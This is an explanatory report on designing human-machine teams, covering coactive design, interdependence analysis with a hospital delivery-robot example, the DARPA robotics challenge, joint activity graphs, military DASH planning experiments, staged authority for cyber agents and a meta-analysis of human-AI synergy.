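Observability means that each partner shares the relevant parts of its status and knowledge, and can notice and interpret what the others share. The search robot shares what it knows when it marks a corner as unseen on its map. Otherwise the leader may cross off a room with a survivor still in it. The dog handler might carry a tracker that shows the robot where she is, because the robot may otherwise drive into the next room and drown out the tapping she is listening for.

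A partner is predictable if others can plan around its actions, and it has to plan around theirs in return. If the robot always comes back within forty minutes, the leader can have a fresh battery waiting, but if it returns at odd times for no clear reason, someone has to wait at the entrance. If rescuers always keep to one side of a corridor, the robot can pass them without stopping.

Some roboticists distinguish predictable movement, which matches what an observer expects, from legible movement, which lets the observer infer the goal. Johnson and colleagues use one word for both. The distinction matters when people work within reach of a robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, cites experiments in which the way a robot moved affected collaboration even though its movements achieved its immediate task.

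People seem to care about predictability without being prompted. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predicting it. The resulting theory separates several kinds of predictability, using a distinction from uncertainty theory between doubt due to missing knowledge and doubt due to chance. For example, a nurse may find a robot hard to predict because she is new to it or because its behaviour varies randomly, and training would help only with the first problem.

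Directability is the ability to influence what a partner does and to accept influence in return. It covers orders, suggestions, warnings and information likely to change someone's mind. The search leader directs the robot when she calls it to the wall where the handler heard tapping. The robot influences her when it reports a sagging ceiling and she pulls her people out of the corridor.

Users of office agents notice when directability is missing. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long pieces of work to AI, participants said it tended to "steamroll right ahead" until it had a finished product. Some wanted the agent to check in partly to slow it down, so that they could keep up. They needed time to decide whether to stop it, which a stop button alone would not have given them.

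Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide only enough of all three to support the relationships they have chosen, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* connects this advice with common ground, which is the relevant knowledge and assumptions that partners share. It argues that interdependence determines what is relevant. If the search leader plans around the robot's return, she needs to know its battery level but has much less use for the speed of each wheel.

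Other researchers divide the partners' needs differently. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, name five functions that a design must support, including detecting events, making sense of them and seeing a situation from another's perspective. They add fourteen rules of thumb drawn from earlier literature. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) bases its questionnaire items on eight characteristics of a cooperative partner, including observability, directability, reliability and the ability to assess oneself.

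The longer lists are better for diagnosis. A machine can be fully observable and still misreport its abilities, and a designer who checks only the three requirements might miss that. But the questionnaires record what users perceive, so a low score for directability could mean that the agent doesn't respond to corrections, or that nobody has told its users how to make them. The three requirements are easier to design from, because a designer can turn each into a question about a particular step of the work.

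### Interdependence analysis on a hospital ward

Designers often divide a task into parts and assign each part to whoever does it best. Johnson and colleagues object that this hides the work of coordination. They cite the organisation theorists March and Simon, who remarked that problems of coordination disappear if one takes the assignment problem literally. Interdependence analysis starts with the same division of the task but adds further steps:

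1. Split the task into steps small enough to examine.
2. List the capacities each step needs, including what someone has to sense, know, decide and do.
3. List the possible arrangements, with one party performing the step and others supporting, and rate everyone in each role.
4. Compare the ratings to find which arrangements could work and where help is essential or merely useful.
5. For each arrangement worth supporting, write down who must see what, who must foresee what, and who must be able to direct whom.

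The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for a performer and a supporter.

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Has no way to help |

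A robot that usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes fails is a yellow performer. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds is orange for anything heavier.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicine in a locked drawer from the pharmacy to a ward, where a nurse gives it to a patient. The following ratings are invented, and a real design team would have to establish them by observation and testing.

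| Step | Capacity needed | Robot performs | Nurse supports | Nurse performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the hospital | Get past people, beds and trolleys | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Red |
| Enter the ward | Open a heavy door and go through | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| Check that the dose is current | Know of any change since packing | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
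| Give the medicine | Identify the patient and judge whether it is safe | Red | Red | Yellow | Yellow |

Only the nurse can perform the last step, though the robot can make it more reliable by scanning the patient's wristband and comparing it with the label. The nurse could do the first two steps herself by fetching the medicine, but that would take her off the ward, so the hospital chooses to have the robot carry it, with her help.

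This choice creates two requirements. If a bed blocks the corridor, the nurse has to see that the robot is stuck and be able to send it by the other lift. She also needs a few minutes' warning before it reaches the door, or it may wait outside while she is busy with a patient. An experienced engineer would probably think of both requirements without a table.

The third row is easier to miss. A plain task split gives packing to the pharmacy, transport to the robot and administration to the nurse. All three can do their parts correctly and the patient can still get the wrong dose. Suppose the pharmacy packs the drawer at 10:00 and a doctor halves the dose at 10:05, while the robot is in a lift without a network connection. The pharmacy has finished its part, the robot keeps going because it has not received the change, and the nurse was at another bedside when the doctor made it.

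Neither the robot nor the nurse reliably catches a change in dose, but each has information the other lacks. The robot has an exact record of the prescription it is carrying. The nurse can look up the current one, or may have heard about the change from the doctor. So the robot has to display the dose and the time of the prescription (observability), keep the drawer locked until the nurse has compared them with the current record (predictability), and take the medicine back if she rejects it (directability). The nurse's check is a soft dependency only as long as the dose stays the same.

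The analysis does not determine which mechanism to use. Either a screen on the drawer or a message to the nurse's phone would meet the first requirement. Johnson and colleagues describe this part of the method as more of an art than a science. They also require designers to go back through the analysis after every change, because a mechanism that helps one relationship can damage another.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) argue in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* that capacity is too narrow a test, and they add willingness and external factors to the table for both performer and supporter. The nurse can open the door but may resent walking over to it ten times a shift, and hospital rules may forbid the robot from unlocking its own drawer even if it is able to. Willingness can also depend on the role. For example, a person might gladly carry a heavy object with a robot but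 prefer to carry a light one alone.

This extension is sensible, at least for people. What a robot's willingness adds to its programmed priorities is less clear, although Centeio Jorge and colleagues also treat machines as agents with intentions. They evaluated the extended table in two interviews with pairs of participants and one focus group of five experts. That is enough to find confusing parts, but not to show that teams designed with the table perform better.

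### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The best-known use of coactive design was in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a vehicle, drive it along a road and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt and a connection delay of at least half a second.

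DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. The IHMC team, which included members of the coactive design group, accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth and designed for a robot and an operator working together. Interdependence analysis helped the team decide where to put its effort during the nine months of preparation. Because the connection was delayed, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the robot had to walk reliably on its own. She could recognise a hose far more reliably than any software the team was likely to write, so the team didn't write software for that task.

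The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to stand. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. She made 34 such adjustments across the five hose runs after first placing the hose.

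A virtual arm showed the operator each movement before the robot made it and turned from green to red if the real arm couldn't reach. She used it for 99% of arm commands. For the other 1% she had to control individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues say the team would have failed three of its five hose runs without that option. A designer who judged features by how often people used them would have removed joint control.

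To automate the grasp, the team's engineers first recorded a successful sequence of movements and played it back as a script. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and an uninterrupted script gave the operator no chance to check it either, so the grasp often failed. The engineers then let her step through the script and preview each movement. This helped her see a mistake coming, but she still had to abort and write a new script. In the final version she could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

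During the hose runs the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the operator could now repair failures while the task continued, and she recovered from all eight.

IHMC won with 52 of 60 possible points, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's, so its lead over Worcester didn't come from falling less. Among the leading teams, IHMC was neither the fastest nor the one that used the least bandwidth. These results are consistent with the explanation Johnson and colleagues prefer, that their system could recover when things went wrong.

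The result can't show that coactive design caused the win. The teams differed in their engineers, operators, walking software and much else, and no team entered a version of the same system designed without interdependence analysis. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design. They claim that the method makes such inventions repeatable, but a single entry can't test that. They were also reporting on their own method.

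The history of the grasping script is better evidence, because the robot, the task and the organisation stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and intervene changed. But the engineers also kept learning, and Johnson and colleagues give no failure counts for the earlier versions. A proper test would give several teams the same robot and assign the method to only some of them. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations separate a team's competence from the robot's and report how much the partners had trained together.

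*Who Is Helping Whom?*, a study of a cooperative cooking game, shows why a final score is a poor measure of teamwork. Earlier work had inferred cooperation from AI agents' high scores. The study paired leading agents with human participants and with models of human players, and measured how much each partner's actions relied on the other's. It found consistently little interdependence, and a higher score didn't necessarily mean better teamwork. The result is also a caution for supporters of coactive design, since it suggests that two partners can sometimes do well while working mostly separately.

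IHMC applied the method again in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, which used real robots. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) used it to shape the screens on which expert operators create and supervise a humanoid's movements.

### Three ways that help goes wrong

Analysts have since applied interdependence analysis to aircraft, network security and military units, among other things. The three recurring design failures are known as "breaking what is working", "black box help" and "the incomplete solution".

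New technology breaks a working arrangement when it cuts off information that people were using. The first grasping script did this by hiding the grip from the operator. Beierl and Tschirley found a similar problem in proposals to add robots to US Marine fire teams, where the robot interfered with the marines' usual communication. Or suppose the hospital's managers install an automatic door to save the nurse a walk. She used to read the label on the drawer when she let the robot in, but nobody had listed that check as part of opening the door. Now the robot enters by itself and she no longer reads the label.

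Black box help also lacks observability, but the technology is new and was opaque from the start, so nobody loses an existing view of the work. If the pharmacy buys software that reorders its queue by urgency, a nurse waiting for a painkiller can't tell whether the order is next, far down the list or missing. When she phones the pharmacy, the staff can't tell her either. Poor observability may also help explain why people often struggle to recover when automation fails.

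An incomplete solution is a machine that designers bring in to relieve overloaded people but that covers only part of their job, so the remainder becomes a new burden. An analysis of uncrewed surveillance systems for small Marine Corps units found five missing feedback loops that left the marines with more to do. Automated systems for avoiding other aircraft had trouble with traffic that didn't cooperate. A delivery robot would be an incomplete solution if it brought medicine to the ward but couldn't take back unused doses, leaving the nurse to store, record and return them by hand.

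The categories overlap and come largely from people who already favoured the method, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a theory of why designs fail. A designer can't find any of these faults by examining the machine's own task. The script reproduced the recorded movements and the automatic door opened, but both designs left out something that someone else had needed from the old way of working.

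### Joint activity graphs

An interdependence table helps people at the design stage, but a machine can't act on it while the work is under way. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependence design principles in practice*, tried to close this gap with joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can execute. Each graph is a tuple (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*):

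- *J* is the set of smaller activities that make up the activity, each with a graph of its own.
- *s* is the synthesis function, a rule for combining their results.
- *I* and *O* are the activity's inputs and outputs.
- *B* is the set of bindings, which record whose output becomes whose input.

Going out to lunch, for example, consists of eating and paying. If the synthesis function is "and", lunch succeeds only when both succeed. Using "or" would describe a different activity, in which eating without paying counts as success.

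Software can use the bindings to work out who needs a piece of news. Information is relevant to an activity in progress if it matches one of that activity's inputs, or an input of an earlier activity whose output the current one uses. A drone following a planned path takes only the path as input. But the planner used a list of obstacles to produce that path, so a newly discovered obstacle also matters to the drone. In the hospital, the current prescription would be an input to checking the dose. A change to the prescription at 10:05 would then be relevant to everyone taking part in the delivery, including the robot.

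The graph leaves the assignment of tasks to a separate program, which Vignati and colleagues call an engine. The engine tracks who is taking part in each activity and applies a strategy for sharing out the work. They tested the graph and engine together in a version of capture-the-flag, with drones that could carry the flag and ground devices that acted as mines. The same graph was used for teams of five to 23 machines in simulation, and the researchers also ran games on real hardware with five or six machines a side. When opponents knocked out the drones going for the flag, others detected that the job was unfilled and took it over.

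One failure resembled a missing row in an interdependence table. A drone carrying a mine detected that a teammate had dropped out and went after the flag instead. Picking up the flag required a free gripper, but nobody had told the drone to empty its gripper when it switched tasks, so it kept trying to grab the flag while still holding the mine.

Vignati and colleagues report that their distributed teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with lost communications and lost members, but they state this only in general terms, without scores. People can connect to the engine through a screen, but all the players in the capture-the-flag games were machines, so the games don't show whether a person would find the engine's proposals timely or understandable.

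*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) also represents joint work as a graph, linking each function to the resources and information it needs. Designers can simulate this work over time and see, for example, that one partner's action can't start until another's has finished. The framework is meant for exploring designs that don't yet exist, and it still needs validation.

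### Software agents and the people who receive their work

Matthew Johnson, lead author of *Coactive Design*, claimed in a presentation of the same name that the approach works the same way for robots, AI and software agents. The same needs do seem to apply to software agents. The accountant who gives an agent her invoices has to see which ones it has matched, know when it will stop and ask, and be able to correct it halfway through. But there is much less evidence that designing for these needs improves the work of software agents.

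*AgentGUI* (2026) describes one of the more direct tests of observability and directability, using a program that lets a person watch, steer and coordinate several long-running agents. It reports that a user study supported the value of observability, and that an experiment gave some support to the idea that steering can keep agents from drifting off their task. The users were few and similar to one another. In the steering experiment, an automated manager did the steering, and the results measured the amount of work the agents completed, not its quality. The paper leaves live steering by people to future work, so directability, the need that office users complained about most vividly, remains largely untested here.

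Meeting the three needs of the person who runs an agent may also leave out the colleague who receives the work. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. They note that meeting these needs hasn't settled whether to call AI a teammate, and their own respondents disagreed about whether AI should take initiative or own outcomes. They also asked what people expect when a colleague passes on work done with AI. The recipient often can't see how the work was done or which parts anyone checked.

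Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work passed on by a colleague. These workers estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. They had to check and repair the work, which used up some of the time the senders had saved.

If the accountant's manager uses the reconciled accounts to decide which suppliers to pay, he depends on both her and her agent, so the interdependence table needs a column for him too. He needs to see which matches the agent made without review and be able to send a doubtful one back before the money leaves the account.

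## How tasks are divided and handed over

The accountant's manager can send back a doubtful match, but someone then has to correct it. If he assumes the accountant will do it and she assumes her agent will, the invoice stays wrong. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. A team can divide the work beforehand, change the division while the work is under way, or have the person and the machine do a task together.

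### Fixed, changing and shared work

In a fixed split, each partner gets the parts it does comparatively well. To help designers decide, the psychologist Paul Fitts published a well-known list in 1951 comparing the strengths of people and machines. Being better at a task isn't enough reason to be given it. A nurse carries medicine more reliably than a delivery robot, but the ward needs her more for other work. Only designers or managers may change the split, and they do so between jobs, usually after an accident, a software update or a change in the rules. Handovers come at the same points every time, so people can learn what to expect at each. For example, the robot always delivers the locked drawer together with the dose and the time of the prescription.

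A fixed division of tasks between operator and machine suits only the conditions its designers had in mind. A robot that steers better than its operator in a clear corridor may steer worse in smoke. Adjustable autonomy lets the division change with conditions, so that the machine does more or less on its own during the task. Either the operator or the machine can make the change, with the machine following a rule set in advance.

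*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gathers 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers. Several concern what should trigger a change in who does what. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for automation to give the most help when the user is busiest and somewhat less when she has little to do, and to adapt once she ignores a critical amount of information. NASA requires a robot that exceeds its safety threshold to take protective action, such as stopping, or to ask the operator to take control.

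The rule about ignored information is hard to apply because a machine can't easily tell whether an operator has missed information or decided it doesn't matter. An operator may rightly ignore five heat alarms because she knows they come from a boiler. If the robot treats her silence as a sign of overload and takes over the search, it takes control away from the person who knows what caused the alarms.

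Whoever hands over a task has to pass on enough information for the other to continue it. Mavridou and colleagues want procedures that specify the state of the system before and after the change. The FAA requires the system to show whether the person or the machine should perform an operation at a given time, and the system's warnings of a coming failure should come early enough for the user to adjust. A search robot that returns control to its operator would therefore report its position, its next planned movement and the fault that made it stop. It should also stay in place until the operator confirms having control, or nobody may be driving for a moment.

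When a handover fails, the robot should stay in a safe state and alert the operator, which is more cautious than what the evacuation vehicle did when its message didn't get through. One international standard also requires a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace before a robot resumes autonomous work after a failure, so the robot can't resume on its own.

Partners share a task when both work on it at once, as when a person and a robot carry a stretcher or a nurse and a robot both check a dose. Each can adjust its own part, such as by slowing down on the stairs, as long as it keeps the other informed. A larger change, such as turning back, needs one partner to have the final say. Such a change usually follows a disagreement or a sign that one partner is in difficulty, and the partners most need to be clear about who leads from then on.

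### Human-led, robot-led and shared functions

Mavridou and colleagues sorted their requirements into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones, then marked who leads in each. People lead when they configure the robot, set its level of automation or authorise a restart. The robot leads when it reports its condition, announces a change of mode, explains a recommendation, reports that it can't solve a problem or enters a safe mode. Most robot-led functions are duties to keep people informed, so "robot-led" doesn't mean that the robot commands anyone.

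These labels only loosely fit the older levels-of-automation scale. Mavridou and colleagues match human-led functions to steps 1–4, shared functions to steps 5–6 and robot-led functions to steps 7–10. But at step 9 the machine decides whether to inform the person, while NASA's standard requires a robot to announce every mode change in a safety-critical operation.

A single failure can involve all three kinds of leadership. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot detects that a motor is overheating and pulls over to the side of the corridor. The robot leads this step because it can react at once. A technician then decides whether it should continue slowly to the ward or wait for someone to collect the medicine. If he decides to have the medicine collected, they carry out the plan together, with the robot unlocking the drawer and the technician emptying it. For this to work, the robot has to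 report the type and severity of the fault. If it reports only "error" instead of "motor hot, can travel 20 metres slowly", the technician has to go and look before he can decide.

Shared functions need the clearest statement of authority because a person's silence can have opposite effects. If the person does not answer a message, the machine does not act at step 5, where it needs approval, but goes ahead at step 6, where it acts unless the person objects. The screen and the suggestion may be identical in both cases. The evacuation order did not specify which rule applied.

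The five specialists who reviewed the taxonomy described situations, especially under time pressure, in which a robot must guide or temporarily override a person. For example, a robotic arm might reject a command that would swing it into a coworker. Mavridou and colleagues nevertheless keep human override as the last layer of control. The two positions are compatible only if someone has decided how long the rejection stands and who may overrule it. Mavridou and colleagues cite earlier work linking doubt about who is in charge of a shared task to coordination failures and safety incidents.

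Written requirements cover these points least. Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 sources, in fields from healthcare to defence. Only four concerned override and shutdown, three concerned starting or restarting the system, and one concerned recovery from failure. None required a decision aid to indicate its limits. The counts depend on the researchers' choice of documents, which were mostly Western and in English, and they can't show which omissions cause accidents. But they suggest that a designer who copies requirements from existing documents will find plenty about displays and very little about what happens when the robot stops.

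### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force tried out a new division of planning work in 2025. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers joined air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, for three two-week sprints in Las Vegas. The Air Force breaks command and control into 52 decisions, and in each sprint it asked developers to build software for one part of the process.

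| Sprint | Task | People alone | Software | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Find possible, permissible and desirable actions | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | No figure |
| DASH 3 | Draw up courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No figure |

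Only the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 measures people and software working together. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software's error rate was on par with people's. Because everyone worked without the software first, practice may account for some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

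DASH 2 also compared people working alone with people working with software, according to Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy*. But the figures officers gave afterwards describe the software's output, and they don't agree, perhaps because the officers were timing different things. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used Major General Robert Claude's figures, 8 seconds for the software and 16 minutes for people, to calculate that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

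Claude added that some of the machine's plans wouldn't have worked. For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software could pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks normal, so a battle manager has to know the weapon to catch the mistake. Ohlund reported that about 70% of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single fix would have raised that to over 90%.

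Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Because no battle manager can read 300 options under fire, the ranking in practice determined which few anyone considered.

The most often quoted figures come from DASH 3, in which six company teams and an Air Force team built tools for US, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting navy ship. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, software could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

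These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Ohlund also said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative documents into a form its software could use. The operators received the same briefing of about 20 pages and had to remember it under deliberate pressure. Most had trained for air operations but faced problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The software's advantage may be smaller when experienced staff plan a familiar kind of mission from messy data.

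The high score also doesn't show that the developers had solved the problem of the infrared weapon. The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% and the 48% therefore measure a machine and a group of people separately. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for her own work. Her comment describes teamwork, but it is one operator's impression. To measure the team, the Air Force would have to time people while they checked and repaired the machine's plans, then rate the finished versions.

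Checking the plans could greatly change the result. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to check a plan and the software offers ten. Checking all of them takes 40 minutes, about twice as long as people took to produce a plan themselves. If she checks only the top-ranked plan, she finishes in about five minutes but relies on the ranking. The DASH 3 figures can't show whether a combined team does better than its better member would alone.

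The series has since moved toward combining tools, and in May 2026 the Air Force tried several together. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed faster decisions, although analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later sprint in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers collected data on workload. Workload is a better guide to the division of labour than software speed because it can show whether a tool relieves people or adds checking to their work.

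### Smaller headquarters

*The Machine Staff* (2026), an essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, uses the DASH 3 result to argue for redesigning military headquarters. Commanders have large staffs because nobody can absorb all the information a campaign produces. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continually updated judgement of its part of the situation, and every added speciality has to coordinate with all the others. The essay proposes to shrink the part of the staff that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it.

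The cuts would begin with collecting data and assembling briefings, which take many hours and little judgement. Software would also do much of the work of combining intelligence and drafting courses of action, and officers would question the results. The commander would still make decisions about risk. The Pentagon has already moved some way in this direction with Agent Network, which it launched in June 2026. The system scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people still select the targets.

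A smaller headquarters is easier to move and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect, but it has fewer people to spare if something fails. The essay warns that officers may trust polished plans they can't easily check, and that a staff may forget how to plan without the software. For that reason it recommends keeping experienced officers. It also proposes testing the changes at one headquarters before changing the rest.

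The pilot is the best part of the proposal, because the DASH figures alone don't justify the cuts. They show how quickly software drafts a plan from well-prepared material. A commander who wants to remove half the planners also needs to know how many people it takes to find a bad assumption in that plan. Officers learn to criticise plans partly by writing them, so a headquarters that cuts junior planning jobs may run short of capable reviewers ten years later. A pilot lasting a few months wouldn't detect this shortage, so the Pentagon would have to track the officers as well as the headquarters.

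### Widening authority step by step

A cautious organisation can begin by having a person check everything the machine does, then give it more authority as it proves reliable. US Army Cyber Command is trying this with AI agents that help to run, defend and attack computer networks. MeriTalk (2026) reported from an army conference in October that the command had started in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and had since mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents.

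For each task, the command's staff ask whether an agent may do it alone or a person should still check it. People review the agents' work every day, retrain them where necessary and then reconsider what to allow. An agent might be allowed to sort alerts but not to disconnect a server. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that all the work still had a human in the loop, so letting agents act alone is mostly a plan so far. The army had also selected two companies for the first awards under Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that respond to intruders on their own within limits that a human operator sets.

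Eubank described no pass mark, and the choice of one matters. Suppose an agent gets 60 checked tasks right in a row. If it makes mistakes in 5% of tasks, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of such a run is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The run is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 faultless tasks. An organisation should ask for a longer record before it stops checking actions that could shut down a hospital's network than before it stops checking how alerts are sorted.

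An agent's past successes are weaker evidence of how it will perform after retraining, which may correct one fault and introduce another. Attackers also change their methods, so a task that once looked routine may not stay routine. A scheme that grants authority in steps therefore needs rules for taking it away, such as checking all of an agent's work again after each retraining or serious mistake.

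### Software that checks people's work

The Microsoft study of co-workers by Choudhuri and colleagues contains a civilian example with measured results, because the researchers split part of their own analysis between themselves and AI. Two of them read the 22 interview transcripts and labelled passages with codes, short names for the qualities that people valued in a colleague. There were too many codes for two people to keep track of at once, so they had three AI models from different companies apply the same codes and explain each choice.

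The researchers limited the models' authority. The models couldn't invent new codes, and a code took effect only if two of the three models supported it and two researchers then reviewed it. The researchers also did a final review of the transcripts and checked every quotation themselves.

The models' agreement with one another was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers kept about 95% of their original codes after the check. These results show that the coding was stable, but not that it was correct. Three models can make the same mistake, although using models from different companies makes that less likely. The 5% of codes that changed may have been human errors that the models helped correct, or good codes that the researchers abandoned because the models disagreed. The study also gives no estimate of the time saved,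 so it is better evidence that this division of work is practical than that it is worthwhile.

### A role sheet

Before the models began, the researchers settled who would propose a code, who would check it and who would make the final decision. A team can record such decisions on one page. The sheet below is an invented example for the accountant, whose agent has to match 400 invoices with bank payments by the end of the month.

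| Role | Who | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Agent | Suggests a match for each invoice and attaches the documents it used |
| Decides | Agent for small discrepancies, accountant for the rest | The agent's limit is $500 on one invoice and $2,000 in total; no answer means no |
| Acts | Agent | Records approved matches; may not contact suppliers or move money |
| Checks | Accountant | Reads 60 of the agent's own decisions, chosen at random |
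| May stop the work | Accountant or manager | The agent also stops itself if bank records are missing; only a person may restart it |
| Takes over | Accountant for the agent, manager for the accountant | The agent never takes over a person's decision |

The total limit prevents an agent from accepting hundreds of small discrepancies that add up to a large one. The manager may change the sheet only between months, so that nobody has to work out which version applied to a particular invoice.

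Suppose the agent loses access to the bank's records after settling 310 invoices. It stops and sends the accountant a list of those 310, the 12 awaiting her decision and the 78 it hasn't settled, with the reason it stopped and the deadline. It leaves the file unchanged until she confirms she has taken over. When access returns, it waits for her to restart it.

If the accountant falls ill instead, the agent can keep matching invoices within its limits. The 12 doubtful invoices go to the manager with the documents the accountant would have seen. If the manager is away too, those invoices wait, even if a supplier complains about late payment.

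## When the team outperforms its members, and when it does not

The accountant's role sheet assigns her every invoice with a discrepancy above $500, on the assumption that she will judge those invoices better than her agent would. If she judges them worse, her company would do better to leave them to the agent.

Researchers judge whether a team is worth having by comparing it with its members working alone. The team shows augmentation if it outperforms the person, and synergy if it outperforms the better of the two. Suppose the accountant would match 90% of invoices correctly by herself and the agent 96%, but together they match 94%. The agent has augmented her work, but there is no synergy, because it would have done better without her.

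Augmentation is the right test where law or ethics requires a person to decide, as in much of medicine. An organisation that could give the whole task to either partner should test for synergy, because without it the second partner adds cost and leaves the result the same or worse.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The first large attempt to measure both was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many included several conditions or measures, so the experiments yielded 370 comparisons.

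Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. With 25 people in each group, J is about 0.98. If people average 60 on a test alone and 66.4 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is 0.64 before the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but g has no units, so the same value can represent a few seconds saved or a serious medical error avoided.

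The average g was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy, so on the test above the average team would score 2.3 points below its better member. Results differed greatly between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
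| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Creation tasks fairly clearly went better than decision tasks, but it is unclear whether they produced synergy, because only 34 of the comparisons came from them and the interval for them includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that making a picture or a document mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in, so each partner can contribute something different. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

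In the last two rows, teams did worse than their stronger partner when that partner was the AI and better when it was the person. Simple averaging can't explain the gains, because an average of two scores never exceeds the higher one.

The overall estimates have some biases. Small experiments tended to report larger augmentation, a sign that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 could be too high. There was no such sign for synergy. But synergy is measured against whichever partner scored higher, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two scores, so teams look slightly worse than they are. The collection also left out work that neither partner can do alone, such as searching a collapsed building when people can't enter and the robot can't move rubble.

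### What newer models have changed

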